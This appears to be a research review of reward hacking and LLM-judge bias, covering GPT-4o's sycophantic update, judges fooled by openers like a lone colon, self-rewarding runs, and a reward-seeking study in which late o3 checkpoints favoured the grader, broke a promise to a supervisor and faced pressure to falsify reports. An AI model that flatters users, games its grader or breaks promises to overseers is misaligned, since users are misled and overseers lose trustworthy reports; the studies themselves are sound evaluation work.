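The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, on 2 May.

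According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

OpenAI could establish what had gone into the update and that the model's behaviour had got worse, but its explanation of how one caused the other is an inference, and it presented it as such. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably added to the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes training runs that left out one change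 at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the user ratings contributed.

The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.5, and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.8. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.11. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02, so training favors flattery. A modest change in the weights can thus turn a model that avoids flattery into one that learns it, without any change in what either signal rewards.

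The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worst in that situation. The episode fits their conjecture but is only a weak test of it, because so many things changed at once.

Before release, the update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI said the A/B tests lacked the signals that would have revealed the problem. Like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, A/B tests that measure whether users like a model tend to favour one that has learned to please them.

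Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It planned to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. Most of these measures would help detect another sycophantic model, whatever mixture of rewards had produced it.

### When a language model supplies the reward

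Replacing human raters with an LLM judge changes whose mistakes the policy can exploit. Wang and colleagues describe the policy's new target as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. They call an evaluator exploitable wherever it gives the same score to answers of different quality. If a judge gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one, training does not favor the valid proof, and the fabricated one is usually easier to write.

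*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case involving LLM judges that compare a policy's answers with known correct solutions, a task that should leave little room for taste. The judges often accepted replies that contained no answer, only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" or even a single colon. A policy trained on such a judge can collapse into writing little besides these openings. Judges that reason before deciding can also fail this way, as OpenAI's o1 did. Adding cut-off answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data made it much more robust to these openings.

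In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Zhong repeated the training 60 times with different random seeds. In one run, the model learned to praise its own work, with lines such as "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." In other runs, it ended up claiming to have feelings, expressing party loyalty, or writing strings of hyphenated words.

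All 60 runs began from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order, so chance must have decided which habit took hold. This may be partly because the judge barely distinguished between answers. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were a 9. If most answers in a group get the top mark, the few remaining differences are largely noise, and normalising rewards within the group will amplify them. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test which design choices mattered. The judge also changed along with the policy, which wouldn't happen with a separate, fixed judge.

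Self-evaluation is also one of four flaws that *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) deliberately builds into training environments. The others involve proxy metrics, rules that apply only in some contexts, and opportunities to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

A detailed rubric gives the judge less freedom, but it leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. The rubric-trained model discussed earlier got better at the listed criteria and apparently worse at answering, and a judge that interpreted the same list more intelligently would still have missed what it omitted. Rubrics and reasoning may still make a judge harder to exploit, as the developers of GLM-5 found with generative reward models in general, but they also change which errors remain for a policy to exploit.

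### From rewarded habits to following the grader

A policy can learn to write lists because lists earned reward, without representing where the reward came from. If the grader's preferences changed, it would keep writing lists until further training changed its behaviour. Another policy would switch to plain prose as soon as it learned that the grader now preferred prose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this second disposition reward-seeking and tests for it by changing what a model has learned about its grader and observing whether the model's behaviour follows.

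*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that always skips difficult software tests is hacking its reward, but it may do so out of a narrow habit. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes the grader wants good behaviour.

Some models reason openly about graders. In one evaluation, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, worked out what the grader rewarded and returned 4. But a model can also act on information about a grader without mentioning it, and a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore kept the grader's criteria out of the prompt.

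#### Two copies with opposite information

Instead, they trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

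Describing only the grader's taste would not have worked, because a model might infer that users want comprehensions too and write them for the users' sake. Something like this happened in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and changed how it wrote code.

If p is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and q the rate in the second, the measure is

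Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

A positive Δ means the grader prevails. Using log-odds instead of the plain difference keeps the measure sensitive when a feature is already very common or very rare. The researchers ran the same comparison for quotation marks and two styles of error handling. All three features are matters of style with no right answer, so they are in effect surface cues in code.

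Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

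The test also showed greater sensitivity to the grader in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to hack their rewards. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

#### Later versions of o3 side more with the grader

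The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved at different stages of the same run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the rival authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those rivals against each other, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more obedient to everyone. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

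In the promise task, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needs to finish its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
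|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87% even before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and it then kept its promise even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both drew attention to honesty. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports, also showed a small gap in the early version and a large one in the late version.

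Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that accounted for the results. But the evidence comes from one training run, tested mainly on code. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model OpenAI released.

#### Why varied training might matter

A habit such as writing lists raises reward only with graders that score lists higher, while working out what the current grader rewards can raise it with any grader. This is why Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking. The same reasoning suggests that the variety of the training matters as well as its amount.

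Suppose a strategy becomes 1% more common, relative to the alternatives, each time it earns a reward. After 1,000 rewards in a single environment, a narrow habit that works only there and a general strategy of pleasing the grader have both grown by a factor of about 21,000, so whichever was more common at the start is still ahead. If the 1,000 rewards are split evenly across ten environments, each narrow habit is rewarded at most 100 times and grows by a factor of 2.7, while the general strategy can still be rewarded all 1,000 times. Even if the general strategy began a thousand times rarer than each habit, it ends up nearly eight times as common.

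*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. More diverse training can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. If the toy model is right, more diverse training should discourage habits that exploit one grader's tendency to reward lists, but it may encourage models to find out what each grader rewards. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and Van der Weij and colleagues offer the framework from Apollo Research as a way to test them by measuring the pressures that training exerts.

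The argument about variety assumes that models can work out what graders want, and that the general strategy gets about as much reward as the narrow habits. Small models may not be able to work this out, and some training may reward the general strategy too little. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the result shows that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards does not always make a model measurably more reward-seeking.

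## How surface cues sway LLM judges

A developer can change what an LLM judge rewards by rewriting its instructions, without any training. But because the judge responds to the text in its prompt, irrelevant cues in that text can also sway it. In a typical judging call, the prompt contains the instructions, a question and two answers labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge compares the answers in a few sentences and ends with a verdict. A short program called a parser then extracts the verdict and adds it to the tally.

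A cue can enter at any of these steps. The instructions may include a remark from an earlier reviewer, or model names in place of the neutral labels. The order of the answers can also act as a cue, since one has to come first. An answer may contain padding or an invented citation, or may resemble the judge's own writing. The judge's reasoning can then present the cue as a merit, for instance by describing padding as detail. The parser can also bias the result. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a debate between judges in which the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for A.

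A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first does little harm if each model goes first equally often. Suppose models X and Y are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. X's win rate is 60% if it always goes first, but 50% if the two models alternate. If the judge instead picks the longer answer 60% of the time and X always writes more, X's win rate is 60% even when they alternate, because its answer is longer in either position.

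### Answer order

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described position bias, verbosity bias and a possible bias of judges towards their own answers, and most later work starts from these. To test position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then showed each pair of answers to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. The test was hard because both answers came from the same model, and a good judge should often have called a tie.

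In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026. They presented every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5. Repeating the same prompt won't reveal this bias, because a judge can favour the first answer every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs.

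This measure misses reversals that cancel out. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on some close pairs and whichever comes second on others can score zero. Yang, Hou and Yang counted the reversals in their July 2026 audit of eight judges, using LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts of the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7 to 14.7% of those of four MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to have fewer reversals (correlation −0.957).

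Zheng and colleagues proposed showing the judge the two answers in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times, and a tie otherwise. This can lower accuracy when one answer really is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that position swapping lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three judges, possibly because some correct verdicts turned into ties. Random ordering avoids that loss in a large evaluation, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

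### Length

To test whether LLM judges favor verbose answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased version before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Newer results on verbosity bias look contradictory. In the July 2026 audit, the verbosity measure, which uses one fixed, harmless piece of filler, was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* reports that three judges favoured expanded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 judges, with every correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011.

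That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from ordinary answers, in which extra length may be padding or substance. A judge that penalized padding and rewarded substance could end up with a figure near zero. The filler tests isolate padding better, and they suggest that the bias is smaller in stronger judges and can go in either direction.

### Twelve biases under one test

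*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects twelve biases in a framework called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). Most of its tests give the judge a pair of answers, alter one thing that shouldn't matter, and check whether the verdict changes.

| Bias | What CALM changes or compares | Where the cue sits |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swaps the two answers | Set-up |
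| Compassion fade | Replaces neutral labels with model names | Set-up |
| Bandwagon | Claims that most people prefer one answer | Set-up |
| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark about one assistant | Set-up |
| Diversity | Gives one assistant a social identity | Set-up |
| Chain of thought | Tells the judge to solve the problem first | Set-up |
| Refinement awareness | Shows that an answer is a revision | Set-up |
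| Verbosity | Pads the worse answer | Answer |
| Authority | Adds an invented citation | Answer |
| Sentiment | Rewrites an answer in an emotional tone | Answer |
| Fallacy oversight | Breaks the reasoning in an answer | Answer |
| Self-enhancement | Compares the judge's score for its own answer with other models' scores | Answer |

The robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. The consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt again. Both are needed to separate the effect of the change from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when model names appeared and 85.6% when the prompt was unchanged, so the names had no visible effect. Emotional tone changed 20 to 35% of verdicts across the six judges, while repeating the original prompts changed at most 3%.

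In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff applied CALM to typed decision models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* These models return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text, and most are language models retrained for that purpose. They used nine of the twelve biases in CALM, because the other three concern written reasoning or answers, which these models don't produce. They also added three tests, two of which added padding or a citation to the better answer. They measured the excess, CR − RR, and counted a bias only if the lower end of the excess's 95% interval was above five verdicts in 100.

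All eight typed decision models were biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and answer order swayed every one of them. Order hardly affected the five LLM judges from 2026, with an excess of at most 6 verdicts in 100, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Retraining a language model as a typed decision model can apparently add a bias. A claim that most people preferred one answer changed 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for two typed decision models built on it.

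#### When a penalty passes for robustness

CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding passes the test easily. Its error appears only when the better answer is padded. All five of the 2026 LLM judges were biased in that version, much as newer reward models gave lower scores to padded mathematics solutions. Citations had a similar effect on typed decision models. The median model was right on 66% of the original pairs, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and 41% when the better answer had one.

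Some of these penalties may be justified, since the citations were fake and a judge should distrust a fake source. A similar problem affects the most dramatic result, in which a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer took on an emotional tone. Both answers in those pairs reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite could easily remove that advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only rewrites with the same clarity could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

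Most cues mainly reversed close verdicts. Across all cues except emotional tone and citations on the better answer, typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. In several tests, the median model's probability also moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the winner. An evaluation that counts wins would not detect these shifts, but a training run that used the probability as a reward could amplify them.

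### Judges and their own answers

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges and people gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers considered these results inconclusive because the data were limited and the differences small.

A judge may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to account for this by subtracting a separate "gold" judgment of quality from the judge's score. CALM compares the judge's score for its own answer with other models' scores for the same answer, but reports only the size of the difference, not its direction. ChatGPT therefore gets an error of 8.9% even though it scored its own answers lower than the other models did (5.21 against 5.72). Qwen2's error of 16.1% is self-preference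 in the usual sense, because it scored its own answers higher than the others did (7.64 against 6.58).

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also holds the answer fixed, comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer in a medical evaluation with the ranks outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. The bias appeared even when judges weren't told who had written each answer, and showing them the names reduced it by about 8%.

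Labels alone can still sway judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections to avoid the stylistic traces of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections labeled "self" and lower scores to those labeled "other", whether or not the label was true.

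In ordinary text, judges most likely respond to something in the writing, perhaps a familiar style or mistakes they share with the writer. On style, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. As for shared mistakes, if a judge model has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in its own answer and then mark that answer as correct. Hiding who wrote the answer would not prevent this.

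### Why juries gain little

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of one judge. Voting corrects mistakes only if the judges make them on different questions. Let q be the chance that one vote on a given question is right. The majority of three votes is then right with probability

3q² − 2q³

Suppose a jury takes the majority of three votes, each independently right with probability q. If q is 0.8 on every question, the jury is right 89.6% of the time. If q is instead 1 on 80% of questions and 0 on the rest, a single vote is still right 80% of the time, but the jury does no better, because all three votes are wrong on the same questions.

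Yang and colleagues model how q varies across questions with a beta distribution and summarise that variation as an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when votes err independently and 1 when they always err together. Real judges fall in between. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.66 to 0.71 for repeated votes from one MiniMax model and 0.94 to 0.97 for those from one Qwen3 model. At ρ = 0.7, their formula gives three votes that are each 80% accurate a combined accuracy of 80.5%. Five such votes reach 80.7%, compared with 94.2% if they were independent.

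The formula predicted the accuracy of real juries to within two percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B, one vote was right on 46.3% of the pairs and five on 48.2%. (With a judge this weak, independent votes would have made matters worse, since a majority of mostly wrong votes is wrong even more often.)

Mixing models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. One possible reason comes from Lukassen and colleagues, who found that typed decision models and the 2026 LLM judges tended to reverse their verdicts on the same prompts. The prompts' effects on the two groups had a correlation of 0.95. If every model in a jury is biased against an emotional tone, a vote makes the shared error look like a consensus.

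Debate between judges produced larger gains, but they are hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar after exchanging arguments. GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Records of unreadable replies are missing, so it is impossible to check how much the parser contributed.

### Whether the stated reasons reveal the cue

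A judge that writes out its reasons is sometimes easier to audit than a reward model that returns only a number. Ye and colleagues saw judges give citations, including fake ones, as a reason for favouring an answer. But when judges were told that an answer was a revision, they scored it higher while giving much the same reasons as before and never mentioning the revision.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this more systematically, using five small open models to judge summaries. In most experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either one. The researchers then labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program, padded one summary, or made one summary's tone more assertive.

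The study compared three ways for an LLM to judge summaries. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict with a short explanation. In the second, it assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, it had to quote evidence for each criterion and then score the summaries from those notes, which it could not change.

| Effect of padding one summary | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
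|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of verdicts towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations whose wording matches the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Judges were easier to sway when they worked through criteria, perhaps because a criterion such as completeness lets them give credit for padding. In many cases the explanation also shifted towards the cue when the verdict didn't, so a change in the explanation doesn't show what decided the verdict. When the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, judges using either of the first two methods changed their verdicts in 75 to 85% of cases, compared with 5 to 22% for evidence-first judges.

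The advantage of collecting evidence first may be narrower than it appears from these figures. Those judges called a tie on 82 to 94% of the equivalent pairs, which was correct but is only weak evidence of how well they pick a winner when one response is better. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and their judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What happens inside a judge

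As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared these activations for the same answer with and without a cue. They used three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which scored single answers from 1 to 10. From the pairs in which the cue had clearly moved the score, they estimated the direction v in which it had shifted the activations. They could then push an activation h along that direction:

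h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the judge score an unaltered answer much as it would have with the cue, and a negative α brought an answer that had lost points because of a cue back close to its original score. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. Substituting one cue's direction for another's still moved scores, but less than half as far, so the biases seem to share part of a mechanism.

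These experiments show that shifting activations along v is enough to cause or undo a bias, but as Xu and colleagues point out, they don't rule out other routes by which a cue could affect the score. A simple predictor based on these directions also separated answers that a judge would mark down from those it would score fairly, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to fit it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. The predictor needs access to the judge's activations, which commercial services generally don't provide.

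Across a wider set of seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered an answer's score by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while five favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point. This penalty for praise suggests that the judge was partly reacting to the presence of a note, though lowering a score after criticism might be reasonable if the reviews were real.

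### Judges that can check the work

Some judges can run code, query a database or open the files that another model has produced. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such evidence protects judges from false cues. They added one sentence to the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and found that it either failed some requirements or met them all. The claim always contradicted the verdict that the judge had reached without it.

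In one task, a model moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. With the false note in the prompt, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts. A much weaker remark, from someone who admitted to only skimming the work, still overturned about 10%. Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the failures. In 67 to 75% of the two Claude judges' failures, the judge investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. The smaller open models more often stopped investigating too soon or invented evidence.

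The Claude judges were also swayed by the note more often when they had taken more steps. A conflict between the note and the evidence could both prolong the work and make the verdict less stable, so the extra investigation was not necessarily harmful.

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the share of its wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Earlier reviews can be useful evidence, so a judge that ignores them all will miss some good advice. These judges lacked the ability to discount a review that their own checks had refuted.

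### The case for LLM judges

LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons and experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The best judge that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 also reached 85%. Judges may still have improved in the three years between the studies, because a better judge can gain little on a benchmark where the human labels conflict this often.

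Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges, and report Cohen's κ alongside it. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 85%, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.70. For κ to be 0.51, chance agreement would have to be 69%. The raw figure excludes ties and κ apparently includes them, which would account for much of the difference.

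Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that predictors given only the surface form of two answers can reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that shares people's surface preferences could therefore agree with them fairly often without assessing much substance.

They also tested whether judges detect changes that do matter, using scientific claims that either fit or exceed their evidence. Seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that preserved a claim's meaning, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change the verdict. The judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain, for instance by removing "may". Resistance to irrelevant cues is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can detect overconfidence.

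The argument for LLM judges is strongest on questions with right and wrong answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers. A GPT-4o judge originally scored 56.57%, not far above guessing. Norman and colleagues used a different procedure and measured 66.7% for GPT-4o, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Giving the judge a reference answer can also help. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to math problems it could solve on its own, apparently because the answers in the prompt misled it. It failed in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt and in 6 when told to work out the solution first. It failed in only 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given its own solution as a reference. The sample is small, but the separate call makes sense because it lets the judge solve the problem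 without seeing the candidates' mistakes.

In the October 2026 study, 1,000 judgments cost $0.31 to $7.28 with the 2026 LLM judges and $0.02 to $0.20 with typed decision models. Asking a typed decision model in both orders and averaging its probabilities removes position bias by construction. This doubles the cost, but seven of the eight models would still cost less than $0.20 per 1,000 judgments.

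## Distorted win rates and leaderboards, and their statistical corrections

When a judge consistently favors one model for reasons other than quality, a large evaluation can produce a precise but wrong win rate. In the earlier example, two equally good models, X and Y, give answers that differ only in length, and the judge picks X's longer answers 60% of the time. X's win rate should be 50%. The table shows the 95% interval a developer would report after measuring 60%.

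| Comparisons | 95% interval for X's win rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 41–79% |
| 100 | 50.4–69.6% |
| 1,000 | 57–63% |
| 10,000 | 59–61% |

With 25 comparisons, the interval is wide enough to include the truth. With 10,000, it misses by nine points. The interval covers only the variation from one sample of prompts to the next, and this judge would favour X on any sample. For n comparisons, the expected squared error is

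bias² + variance = 0.10² + 0.24/n

From about 25 comparisons on, bias contributes more to the error than chance does, and no amount of extra data removes it.

A ranking goes wrong when the bias is larger than the difference in quality. Suppose a third model, Z, writes as briefly as Y but is slightly better than both X and Y, and would beat X 55% of the time with an unbiased judge. In log-odds, Z's quality advantage over X is 0.20, and X's length advantage is 0.41. If the two effects add up, X beats Z in 55% of comparisons and takes first place, although X and Y are tied for last in quality.

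Real benchmarks have shown effects of this size. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality, because a short answer can leave out something useful. But the same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, moving it from level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to well ahead.

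A bias can also change the scores without changing the ranking. Mistral Large's answers had a win rate of 45.5% when Mistral Large itself was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was. Yet these two judges and Claude 3 Opus all ranked the same five models in the same order.

### Judge scores compared with tests of knowledge and safety

If judges reward style over substance, they should rank models differently from tests with known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024) compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM are collections of conventional tests. Arena-Hard-Auto has a GPT-4 judge compare answers to 500 questions, and Chatbot Arena relies on visitors' votes.

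| Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

These figures support a weaker claim than Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The correlations of 0.40 and 0.51 are positive, and with only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. Human votes also matched the tests only moderately, so part of the gap may reflect what people want from a conversation rather than the judge's mistakes.

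Following models through training is more informative. To do this, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, which combines 152,380 items from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used DPO to further train three models that could already follow instructions on UltraFeedback, and recorded how the scores changed.

| Data used before DPO | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
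|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The Magpie model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto rose from 18.0 to 40.8 while its knowledge score fell. Its safety improved, so the judge's score was not entirely unrelated to quality. The UltraChat model's safety gain was small, and an appendix gives a safety score that would turn it into a loss of 1.1. The changes in instruction following are all small enough to be chance. GPT-4 supplied the labels in UltraFeedback and a later GPT-4 model judged the benchmark, so DPO may simply have trained the models to match this judge's preferences.

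To find out what the judges were rewarding, the researchers had four of them rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across the tested models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

The near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The instructions put style last, just before the verdict, which may have linked the two. A judge's overall preference for an answer may also raise its ratings on every criterion. In a factor analysis of GPT-4o's ratings, correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one common factor.

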